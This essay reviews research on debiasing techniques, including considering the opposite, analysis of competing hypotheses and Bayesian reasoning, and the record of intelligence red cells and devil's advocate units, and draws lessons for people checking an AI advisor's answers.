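In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how likely their choices were to be right. People tend to be overconfident on such questions. Before choosing, some participants had to write down every reason they could think of for and against both answers, and rate how strong each reason was. Their confidence then matched their accuracy more closely. In a second experiment, participants chose first and then wrote down one reason for or against their choice. Writing a reason against it made their confidence more realistic, but writing a reason for it did not.

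One objection was therefore enough to help. But these results are about confidence, and an overseer can judge more accurately how often they are wrong without getting better at telling which answers are wrong.

In one experiment in *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), people with strong opinions for or against the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. People with strong opinions usually judge a study more harshly when it contradicts them than when it agrees with them. The researchers asked some participants to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had been the opposite. This reduced the bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar result.

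An overseer could easily use this question. A lawyer who had asked "would I trust this if it helped the insurer?" might well have looked up the invented quotation in the *Lacey* brief.

The technique also reduces anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to any figure they have just considered. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, found that experts were less influenced by a suggested value after listing arguments against it.

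The alternative doesn't have to be the exact opposite. Explaining how something could happen tends to make it seem more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports three experiments in which participants explained either one hypothetical outcome of an event or two. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias towards the first, whether or not the two were opposites, as long as the second was plausible. A doctor checking an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia could therefore ask what else might cause the symptoms, such as a blood clot in the lung, without having to argue that the patient doesn't have pneumonia.

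Like the hidden profile studies, these experiments can't show whether people got better at detecting errors or just became more willing to doubt in general. Researchers often choose a misleading anchor, so any movement away from it is an improvement. None of the experiments mixed right and wrong recommendations and counted how often people rejected each kind.

### When objections are hard to find

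Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested what happens when people look for many alternatives instead of one or two. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been likely all along. Students read about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then had to list either two or ten ways the losing side could have won.

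In the first experiment, 56 students judged how likely the other side had been to win. In the second, 79 students judged how likely the reported winner had been to win.

| | Chance of the other side winning (first experiment) | Chance of the stated winner (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome given | 55% | 48% |
| Outcome given, no thoughts listed | not tested | 58% |
| Outcome given, two thoughts requested | 45% | 54% |
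| Outcome given, ten thoughts requested | 24% | 68% |

Students who tried to list ten ways the war could have gone differently wrote down far more than other students did, but were the most certain that its outcome was inevitable. Their median rating of the task's difficulty was 6 out of 7, against 3 for students who listed two, and in the first experiment they came up with fewer than seven on average. Sanna and colleagues think the students inferred from this difficulty that there can't have been many ways for the other side to win.

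The backfire didn't depend on which outcome people had read, even though the Gurkha victory was false and the British won the real war. The backfire is the closest laboratory result to rationalised deference, but the students were judging how likely a supposed fact had been and had no advice to accept or reject. The groups were also small, at around 20 each. Two thoughts did no harm, but they didn't clearly help either, because the gap between 54% and 58% in the second experiment was not statistically significant.

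Two follow-ups support the explanation. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, Sanna, Schwarz and Small (2002) had people contract their brow muscles while considering other outcomes. The resulting feeling of effort was enough to produce the backfire. They also found that people who listed many thoughts about the known outcome came to see it as less likely. An overseer who has to give ten reasons why an AI is right might start to doubt it for the same reason.

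In the other follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz (2003) asked people for four or twelve thoughts about how a college football game or the 2000 presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing twelve thoughts again increased the bias, but when people attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge, the trend reversed.

A capable advisor probably makes the backfire more likely. Its answers are usually right, so good objections are scarce, and its fluent explanations may already address the obvious ones. An overseer who has learned to trust the advisor will also tend to conclude from a failed search for objections that the answer is good, when they may simply not know the subject well enough to find any.

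Failing to find a flaw is evidence that an answer is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on the kind of error. Suppose that 5% of an advisor's answers are wrong and that the overseer never imagines a flaw in a right one. If the overseer can find the flaw in 80% of wrong answers, an unsuccessful search cuts the chance of error from 5% to about 1%. If the errors are subtle and the overseer can find only 10% of them, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. The two searches may feel equally thorough, so an overseer who treats them alike will be overconfident in answers where errors are hard to see.

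This suggests asking overseers for one or two objections rather than ten, and reminding them that failing to find any may reflect their own limits more than the quality of the answer. An AI could also write the arguments for both sides. Overseers would then not have to come up with arguments themselves, but they might lack the knowledge to assess the AI's.

### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, brings together articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Heuer worried that analysts settle on a favourite explanation early and then collect evidence that fits it, a habit known as confirmation bias. ACH, which American and British agencies now teach, is meant to prevent this by making analysts compare several explanations at once. It has eight steps:

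1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with help from people who see the matter differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix by rethinking the hypotheses and removing evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
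5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove each hypothesis. The most likely one is usually the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical pieces of evidence, and what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
8. Name future observations that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

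The third step is meant to counter people's tendency to take their favourite hypothesis and look down the list of evidence for support. Working across the rows shows when a piece of evidence fits every hypothesis. For example, a doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is.

The fifth step is the most controversial. In the version that agencies teach, analysts mark each item of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and then add up only the negative marks. A hypothesis with strong support from four items and one strong mark against it therefore loses to one with almost no support and one mild mark against it. Heuer borrowed the idea from the philosophy of science, where a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. Few claims that an overseer has to judge can be disproved by a single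 observation, and evidence usually just makes them a bit more or less likely.

### Where the matrix and Bayes' rule disagree

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability using new evidence. It starts with how likely a hypothesis was beforehand and adjusts for how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has no step for the starting probability, and this omission matters a great deal when the advisor is usually right.

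Suppose an AI that is right 95% of the time gives a lawyer a citation, and the lawyer notices three clues about whether it is right. The numbers below are invented, and the example assumes the clues are independent of one another once we know whether the citation is right. A clue counts as inconsistent with a hypothesis if it had less than a 50% chance of appearing if that hypothesis were true.

| Clue | Chance if the citation is right | Chance if it is wrong | Inconsistent with |
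|---|---|---|---|
| A quick search doesn't find the case | 0.3 | 0.6 | Right |
| The quotation is remarkably helpful to the client | 0.4 | 0.8 | Right |
| The volume and page number fit the court and year | 0.9 | 0.3 | Wrong |

Two clues are inconsistent with the citation being right and only one with its being wrong, so ACH favours "wrong".

To apply Bayes' rule, suppose there are 1,000 such citations. Of the 950 right ones, about 103 would show all three clues (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 10.8%). Of the 50 wrong ones, about 7 would show them (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 14.4%). The lawyer's citation is one of these 110, so the chance that it is wrong is about 6.6%.

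The three clues together are slightly more likely if the citation is wrong, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of an error from 5% to 6.6%. ACH gives the wrong answer because it leaves out the 95% prior probability that the citation is right. Its conclusion that the citation is wrong would be correct only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. A lawyer who followed it in all 110 cases would reject 103 good citations to catch seven bad ones. With a strong advisor, ACH can therefore lower people's criterion for objecting without anyone intending it.

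Counting also doesn't account for how strong each clue is. If the third clue's probability under "wrong" were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the count would still be two against one, but the advice would be 53% likely to be right, even from an advisor that is right only half the time. An analyst could mark this clue as highly inconsistent, but that would only produce a tie, and ACH gives no rule for when to do so.

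### Three explanations for an explosion

One of the first experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) used the 1989 gun turret explosion that killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The explosion suited the experiment because nobody has conclusively established its cause. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues gave 24 employees of a research company three possible explanations: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. A journal published the experiment in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.

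Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. The researchers arranged the evidence so that friction looked like the weakest explanation at first but had the least evidence against it by the end. Half the participants did an ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read, while the others filled one in only after giving their final views.

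Both groups still gave the most points to ramming at the end. The researchers thought the evidence favoured friction, which received an average of 32 points from the ACH group and 29 from the other group. The researchers treat this result as weak evidence, partly because participants sometimes disagreed with them about what the evidence meant.

They also measured whether participants gave more weight to new evidence when it supported what they already believed. Participants did. The correlation between prior belief and later ratings was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, which is not a significant difference. Among people with no experience as analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among experienced analysts, for whom agencies want the technique, ACH made no significant difference.

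The result for novices compares only seven people with five, though it is sometimes cited in favour of ACH. An earlier study by Robert Folker, which Cheikes and colleagues describe, also had mixed results, with ACH helping intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another. Because nobody knows what happened on the *Iowa*, reducing bias on that problem can't be shown to have made people's judgements more accurate.

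### Fifty analysts and four tribes

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a later experiment in which 50 British intelligence analysts worked on a fictional case that did have a right answer. Half of them, chosen at random, first had half a day of ACH training and then had to use the method. The other half could approach the case as they liked and did the training afterwards.

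The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. For each tribe, the analysts knew what share of members had each of 12 attributes, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothing, and which of these attributes the man had. If the attributes are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the third tribe and a 31% chance that he belonged to the largest.

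| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Used all 12 attributes | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Tested how much the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough but no more accurate. The second row is the most worrying for oversight. About half of the untrained analysts took account of how common each tribe was, and ACH training seems to have stopped most people from doing so. An overseer making the same mistake would overlook how often the advisor is right.

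Most trained analysts also ignored the instruction to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. Five followed it, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides, as most of the untrained analysts did. The experiment is therefore a better test of ACH training than of ACH applied as instructed. The result is still useful because an employer can buy the training but can't make people follow a rule they find unreasonable.

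The analysts then gave a probability for each tribe, and Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami analysed these answers in 2018. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The average gap between an analyst's probability and the Bayesian one was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Random answers would have given a gap of 33 points.

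Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, cite this as a sign that ACH can make judgments worse. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so the harm is only a possibility. The evidence against a large benefit is stronger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from ACH reducing the error by 2 points to ACH increasing it by 11 points.

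The one clear improvement was in how well the analysts rated each attribute's usefulness for identifying the tribe. The ACH group's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. But the ACH group didn't turn this knowledge into better probabilities. Untrained analysts who rated the attributes well also tended to give more accurate answers, whereas in the ACH group there was almost no link. This may be because ACH has people look at the evidence row by row and then gives them only a crude rule for combining it.

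### Correcting and averaging the answers

Two statistical steps did reduce the error, without requiring the analysts to think differently. The first corrected probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. If someone puts the chance that an AI's answer is right at 90% and the chance that it is wrong at 30%, the simplest correction divides both by 1.2, which gives 75% and 25%. The researchers mainly used a related method that finds the closest set of numbers adding up to 100%. It cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Simple division cut it slightly more, to 13.

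The second step was to average the corrected answers of several analysts. The average of all 50 was 9 points off, 61% less than the original error, and most of the gain came from the first two or three people.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Answering 25% for every tribe, without reading the evidence, would have given an error of 13.5 points. Repeating the tribes' population shares would have given an error of 9.5 points, about as good as the combined answers of 50 trained professionals after correction. The researchers found that correction and averaging also greatly reduced the error of randomly generated answers, because both pull extreme numbers towards the middle. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which didn't happen with random answers, so the analysts did have some knowledge to pool.

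Dividing an overseer's probabilities by their total makes their stated confidence more sensible but can't change which answer they think is more likely. Averaging the probabilities of two or three independent reviewers can change which answer is favoured, if the organisation can afford that many per case. Averaging won't help much with subtle errors that fool all the reviewers, because it only cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person.

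### Vaguer evidence and other tests

Real evidence rarely comes with exact percentages, so defenders of ACH could fairly complain that the tribe problem was too neat. Karvetski and Mandel therefore used vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check that called one explanation "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants with ratings such as "fairly reliable". Participants first said what probabilities these phrases meant to them, so the researchers could calculate what each person should conclude given those probabilities.

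The ACH group did no better on any measure. Across both groups, the explanation people rated as more likely matched the one Bayes' rule favored, given their own judgments, only 65% of the time. The six cases were three pairs, identical except that the explanations had swapped places, so a consistent person would have given matching answers within each pair. Within pairs, the ACH users' answers differed by 22 points on average and the other group's by 18, but this gap between the groups was just short of statistical significance.

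ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. When a participant had said that a certain kind of informant was right only half the time, reports from such informants should have counted for nothing. In the matrix, they had about a third of the influence of reports from perfectly reliable informants. An overseer might make the same mistake with an AI's supporting arguments by marking each one as consistent with the answer just because its conclusion is that the answer is right.

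Karvetski and Mandel summarise two other experiments. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) had people judge probabilities before and after using ACH. Afterwards, their answers were less coherent and averages across people were less accurate. Users also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. This is a serious weakness in a tool for checking AI, because a model can easily give five arguments that all depend on one mistaken assumption.

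In a trial with 191 law students, those who had learned ACH were no better at looking for evidence that might clear a suspect than those who had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups already preferred questions that could show the suspect was innocent. Only about a third of the ACH group used the matrix.

Research published in 2024 tested the matrix separately from the rest of the method. In the first study, 161 students and staff at a British university saw the same evidence in Heuer's layout, in a matrix with rows and columns swapped, or as text. People who saw the swapped matrix were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence, but Heuer's layout had no such advantage. The second study gave four problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides without any ACH training, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Nearly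 all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who looked solely at contrary evidence, as Heuer's rule requires, did the same. That group had only nine people, so the exact figure means little, but the study suggests that many analysts don't have the problem ACH is meant to correct.

### What defenders of ACH can still claim

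A common defence of ACH is that its matrix leaves a record, so a supervisor can see which evidence an analyst considered and where two analysts disagree, even if the method doesn't make either of them more accurate. This would be useful in AI oversight, where there is often no record of why someone accepted an answer. But a record is useful only if it shows how the person actually decided, and in Dhami and colleagues' experiment many of the matrices would have misled an auditor about that. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence.

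The claim that ACH widens the range of hypotheses is harder to dismiss, because most of the experiments gave participants a complete list and so couldn't show any benefit from thinking of an explanation that nobody had mentioned. Dhami and colleagues do describe two studies in which people using ACH didn't consistently come up with more hypotheses than people using other techniques, but these involved only 27 junior engineers and had no group working without a technique. Hirt and Markman's results give some reason to keep the first step of ACH. It may be most useful when the advisor has answered the wrong question or left out the right diagnosis, since judging the advice "right" or "wrong" doesn't reveal what was missing.

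Looser methods may also succeed where ACH doesn't. In 2021 Stromer-Galley and colleagues tested a web application that kept some elements of ACH but dropped the matrix and let supporting evidence count. Good results from such a tool would be evidence for giving analysts some structure, but not for Heuer's scoring rule, which the tool leaves out.

Another objection is that the experiments are artificial. Participants trained briefly and worked alone on small problems, and the tests of ACH didn't involve an AI's recommendation. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method which can't help with tidy evidence is unlikely to help with messy evidence. I find this only partly convincing, because a matrix might be most useful when there is too much material to hold in one's head. None of the tests with a known answer had more than a dozen or so pieces of evidence.

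Other kinds of training have done better. Sellier and colleagues (2019) studied games that warn players about a bias and give them practice on several kinds of problem, with personal feedback. Players later made better decisions in a case exercise, apparently because they did less to confirm their first idea. ACH training usually lacks this feedback, so analysts can fill in matrices for years without learning whether their conclusions were right.

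Analysts can also learn to use starting probabilities. In a 2015 study by Mandel, which Karvetski and Mandel describe, intelligence analysts judged the probabilities of two hypotheses and then chose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the hypothesis they had judged more likely across all eight problems. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did. The training used tree diagrams that split a number of cases into groups, much like dividing 1,000 citations into 950 right and 50 wrong. An overseer who draws such a tree has to begin with how often the advisor is right, the step that ACH leaves out.

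## Red cells and devil's advocate offices in intelligence services

With Heuer's matrix, one analyst does all the challenging. Intelligence services have also given that job to whole offices, some of which have lasted for decades. These offices are the closest thing to a long field trial of assigned dissent, although the public record includes no proper measure of how well they performed.

A red cell challenges conclusions mainly in written papers. It usually works outside the departments whose conclusions it questions and reports to someone senior. For example, the devil's advocate in Dutch military intelligence reports directly to the service's director (Claver, *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*).

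People often confuse red cells with the red teams that attack a computer network or an AI model to find its weaknesses. A 2004 American law adds to the confusion by using "red-team analysis" for the kind of work that red cells do. Attackers can usually prove a weakness exists by exploiting it. A red cell disputes a judgment about the world, such as whether a neighbouring country is planning a war, and events may take years to show who was right.

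### A proposal that American agencies turned down

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, surprising both Israeli and American intelligence. Two days earlier, an American interagency report had called a major war unlikely. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how William Colby, then head of American intelligence, responded by seeking an automatic challenge to whatever the agencies agreed on. The staff spent most of 1974 working out who should provide it.

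The managers interviewed were mostly against the idea. Some said that an assigned critic takes more and more extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that nobody had grounds to believe. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for national estimates, was in effect worried about false alarms. He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are.

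In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed to Colby, as a compromise, that a senior officer play devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if they were wrong. Weighing the effort of dissent against the harm of a missed error would lead to a similar rule, because it would reserve dissent for cases where a miss does serious harm. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

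### Team B and the Soviet Union

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, believed that official estimates understated Soviet progress in strategic weapons. It asked for a competing analysis in 1975, but Colby put it off. The board got one in 1976, when President Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of the Republican Party. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), the exercise was partly meant to placate that wing.

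Three panels of outside experts, known as Team B, worked from the same data as the government's analysts. One panel studied low-altitude air defences, another studied missile accuracy, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found the two technical panels useful, and said that their members and the government's analysts had listened to each other. It criticised the panel on objectives, whose organisers had drawn its members from one end of the range of opinion, making the result "predetermined". That panel also spent much of its time attacking old estimates when it was supposed to be writing an alternative to the new one. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate outsiders.

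The senators declined to judge whether Team B was right. A declassified CIA critique, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called Team B's charge that the agencies consistently underestimated Soviet intentions "far too simplistic", but agreed that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), a sympathetic introduction to extracts from Team B's report, argues that American analysts still have some of the bad habits Team B criticised, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation. Many historians think the panel on objectives exaggerated the Soviet threat, though its criticism of the analysts' methods could still be right.

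It is also unclear how much the exercise changed. A newspaper reported that Team B had reversed the official estimate, which the senators said was incorrect. But Senator Gary Hart argued in a separate statement that Team B had intimidated people with more balanced views. Someone also leaked details to the press, so the panel's conclusions could influence the public debate regardless of what was in the estimate.

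Team B was a single exercise, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from it, but the way its organisers chose the third panel illustrates why sincere dissent informs a decision-maker only if the dissenter could have agreed. As far as anyone knows, the panel's members believed what they wrote, and authentic dissent of this kind did better in the group experiments. Their dissent still had little value as evidence, because people chosen for thinking that the threat is greater will probably report a greater threat whether or not it exists.

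### The CIA Red Cell

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, ordered the creation of the Red Cell within two days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. According to an account reposted on the blog Isegoria, Tenet told its founders to say things that others didn't and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* describes a small group, mostly of CIA analysts, that began with terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects. Analysts from other agencies have sometimes joined it for a tour of duty.

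Its papers were meant to provoke thought rather than give an authoritative assessment, which makes them hard to score. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, the cell wrote a memorandum titled "If Saddam Should Accept Exile…". Saddam Hussein did not go into exile, but the paper wasn't wrong, because it never predicted that he would. It can be judged only by whether it was useful to its readers, and the public record doesn't show whether it was.

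Marchio calls the Red Cell a success but doesn't name a decision that it changed. The cell was about a year old when American agencies concluded, wrongly, that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It did not prevent the mistake, whatever it wrote on the subject. The presidential commission that investigated the Iraq failure asked for more contrarian analysis, from groups "licensed to be troublesome". It added that these groups should not always argue for the harder line, as Team B had.

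One of the declassified papers, dated 13 March 2003, is number 107. If the numbers run in sequence, the cell wrote about six reports a month in its first year and a half. Someone with access to all of them could identify the claims that events later tested and count how many were right. That would give an estimate of a red cell's detections and false alarms, but no such count is public.

### Doubts about the house in Abbottabad

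In early 2011, American analysts thought Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) recounts that their estimates of the probability ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. President Obama said the discussion of these estimates was confusing.

Accounts differ on where the lowest figures came from. In a radio interview for WUSF (2014), Friedman attributed them to a deliberately sceptical CIA red team. In Bob Woodward's Washington Post account, quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011), Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, put the chance at about 40%, while several assessments put it at 60% to 80%. The Associated Press (2011), citing a television documentary, reported that Obama had convened a red team of terrorism experts to take a fresh look. They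 were more doubtful, mainly because they didn't think bin Laden would risk having so many visitors.

Obama ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden was there. Finding bin Laden there doesn't show that the red team's 40% estimate was wrong, because if it was correct, he would still turn up in four out of ten such compounds. Finding him was twice as likely if the true chance was 80% as if it was 40%, so the outcome favours the higher estimate by only two to one. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that the raid's success doesn't prove it was a reasonable risk, and that by most accounts Obama was more pessimistic than the advisers.

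The doubts may therefore have lowered Obama's confidence without changing his decision. A challenge changes a decision only if it moves the estimate past the point where a different choice becomes better. If a 40% chance of getting bin Laden was enough to justify the raid, Obama had reason to give the same order at 40% as at 95%.

Friedman advises remembering when an estimate comes from someone whose job is to doubt, which means giving it less weight. Here that would have made little difference. The plain average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is about 69%, and counting the red team's 40% at half weight raises it only to about 73%. The red team's argument about visitors was more useful than its number, because other analysts could examine the argument for themselves.

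As far as the published accounts show, the team examined only this one question, so nobody can say whether it would have been just as doubtful about a compound that really was empty.

### The Israeli unit before October 2023

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel created a devil's advocate office of the kind American managers had resisted. It is part of Aman, the military intelligence directorate, and is known by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra*, roughly "the opposite view". Its staff criticise the prevailing assessment and suggest alternatives, usually using the same information as other analysts.

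In the weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the head of the unit repeatedly challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report based on a letter the officer wrote in December 2023. According to the letter, the officer sent papers on 21 and 26 September to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. The officer also made the case at a yearly assessment meeting on 26 September and, the next day, at a weekly discussion that the head of military intelligence attended.

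The argument was that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. The prediction was right in the most important respect, but as reported it gave no date and didn't describe a mass assault across the border, so a reader could have taken it as a warning of rocket fire. The account also comes from the person whose warnings failed, although an inquiry could easily check the papers.

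The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* reports that senior officials ignored both papers and that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff. The unit's assigned role may have made its warnings easier to dismiss, since everyone knew it existed to disagree. But that can't be the whole explanation, because superiors also ignored people who had not been assigned to dissent. Researchers at IDA, an American defence research institute, found that junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm on several occasions and were ignored too. Wyss (2024), in *The October 7 Attack*, likewise treats the disaster as an accumulation of failures rather than one glaring mistake.

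Whether the officials should have believed the unit depends on its record of other warnings. Suppose, as an invented example, that a major war follows 20 of every 1,000 months. A selective unit warns before half of the wars and in 5% of the quiet months, while a nervous unit warns before every war and in half of the quiet months.

| | Warnings before a war (20 months) | Warnings in quiet months (980 months) | Chance of war after a warning |
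|---|---|---|---|
| Selective unit | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| Nervous unit | 20 | 490 | 4% |

Suppose one unit warns so readily that it never misses a war, but its warning raises the chance of war only from 2% to 4%. A more selective unit misses half of all wars, but its warning should worry people far more. After an attack, either unit could produce a paper showing that it had predicted it. No public tally shows which unit the Israeli one resembled in September 2023.

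Even a 4% chance might justify a small precaution, such as calling a few more soldiers back to the border over a holiday. Officials set too high a standard for acting if they asked only whether they believed the warning.

### Four famous cases and no denominator

| | Was the dissent right? | Did it change the decision? | Other warnings by the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team B on Soviet objectives | Disputed, and probably too alarmed | It did not reverse the estimate | None, as it was a single exercise |
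| CIA Red Cell | Many papers made no prediction | No public example among the cases here | Apparently over 100 reports by March 2003, with no public score |
| Abbottabad red team | It leaned the wrong way | No | None known |
| Israeli unit in 2023 | Largely, though it was vague | No | Papers over five decades, with no public score |

These cases are well known because something dramatic happened. After a disaster, historians look for a neglected warning, and in a large organisation they will usually find one. They rarely look for papers that predicted a war in a year when none occurred. The public evidence therefore contains far more of a unit's detections than of its false alarms, which may make red cells look more accurate than they are. The evidence is also biased the other way, because when a challenge leads analysts to correct a draft before anyone acts on it, there is no disaster for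 historians to study.

These units also lack a comparison group. Israel had a devil's advocate office in 2023 and was still surprised, but nobody knows how many surprises it would have suffered since 1973 without one. Services also tend to create such units just after a failure, when everybody is more careful anyway. If the next few years go well, the unit may get credit for an improvement that would have happened without it.

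### What the evaluations measured

Agencies could have collected better evidence themselves. A 2016 RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that American agencies were using structured techniques more but didn't systematically evaluate them. These techniques are set procedures for analysis, including devil's advocacy, Team A/Team B debates and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

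In a pilot study, Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 finished intelligence publications. Those that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications, but in some, readers couldn't see the key assumptions or the logic behind the technique.

A broader range of outcomes is only a modest point in favor of structured techniques. A paper that lists six outcomes is more likely to include the one that happens than a paper that lists two, but it may leave the reader no better prepared. Analysts may also choose structured techniques for the most open-ended questions, where any competent paper would discuss many outcomes. Artner and colleagues proposed evaluating the techniques through interviews, larger reviews and controlled experiments under realistic conditions. The later trial of ACH (analysis of competing hypotheses) with British analysts was roughly such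 an experiment, and it showed no gain in accuracy.

An agency can also adopt a technique without its analysts using it. In a survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, about one in three said they never used structured techniques. Analysts who had trained in these techniques, or who thought them valuable, were more likely to use them.

Most evaluations of the standing offices come from insiders. Claver and van de Meeberg (2021), in *Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)*, concluded that the Dutch office gives managers valuable feedback on the service's overall performance. By then, its work had expanded from individual assessments to how the whole service operates. That may be useful, but it is closer to auditing than to arguing that a particular conclusion is wrong, and a manager's appreciation doesn't show that the service makes fewer mistakes.

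The fullest account of the Israeli unit is a 2023 book by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, which includes the recollections of four people who held senior posts in it. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review published by the Israeli research institute INSS, reports their view that the unit succeeds if competition makes the main analysts sharpen their work and expose their assumptions, even if the unit's own assessments turn out to be wrong. This is a reasonable aim, and it fits the finding that disagreement can help a group even when the dissenters are wrong. It is also a convenient standard for the unit, because it could be met even if every one of the unit's assessments were wrong. Testing whether the unit's challenges help would require comparing the main analysts' accuracy on questions it had challenged with their accuracy on similar questions it had left alone.

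### Trust, access and friction

The cases are better evidence about how organisations treat dissenters, since people inside an organisation can see that directly. According to the Israeli book, the unit was most effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the person running it. Cause and effect could run either way, because a chief presumably learns to trust a unit that has been useful. In both cases, a formal position in the organisation isn't enough to make a dissent office effective.

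Access to decision-makers matters for the same reason, but it doesn't guarantee that a warning will persuade them. In September 2023, by the unit head's account, the warning reached everyone who needed to see it and the head of military intelligence attended one of the discussions, but the officials kept their existing view. Requiring decision-makers to reply in writing and say what evidence would change their minds might do more than adding another name to the distribution list, although none of these cases tested such a rule.

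According to INSS, the book describes critics using methods meant to shock and unsettle analysts, which damages relations with them over time. The critics may then be left out of everyday discussions and hear less of what the analysts know. Their next critique is more likely to overlook something, which gives the analysts a good reason to ignore it. The book recommends more conversation with the analysts and less confrontation, but a unit that gets on too well with its colleagues might stop disagreeing with them.

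The American debate of the 1970s suggests that a unit can also protect its standing by objecting less often. Marchio observes that the Red Cell ended up much like the unit envisaged in the more acceptable proposals of 1974, a small group outside the main analytic departments that picks important issues. Richard Shryock, who ran the staff's review division at the time, thought the challenger should be someone without the analysts' preconceptions, who would contribute a different perspective more than deep knowledge. This advice is harder to follow when the subject is technical. An outsider can ask a good question about Hamas's motives more easily than about a missile's guidance system, and on Team B the technical experts made the most constructive contribution.

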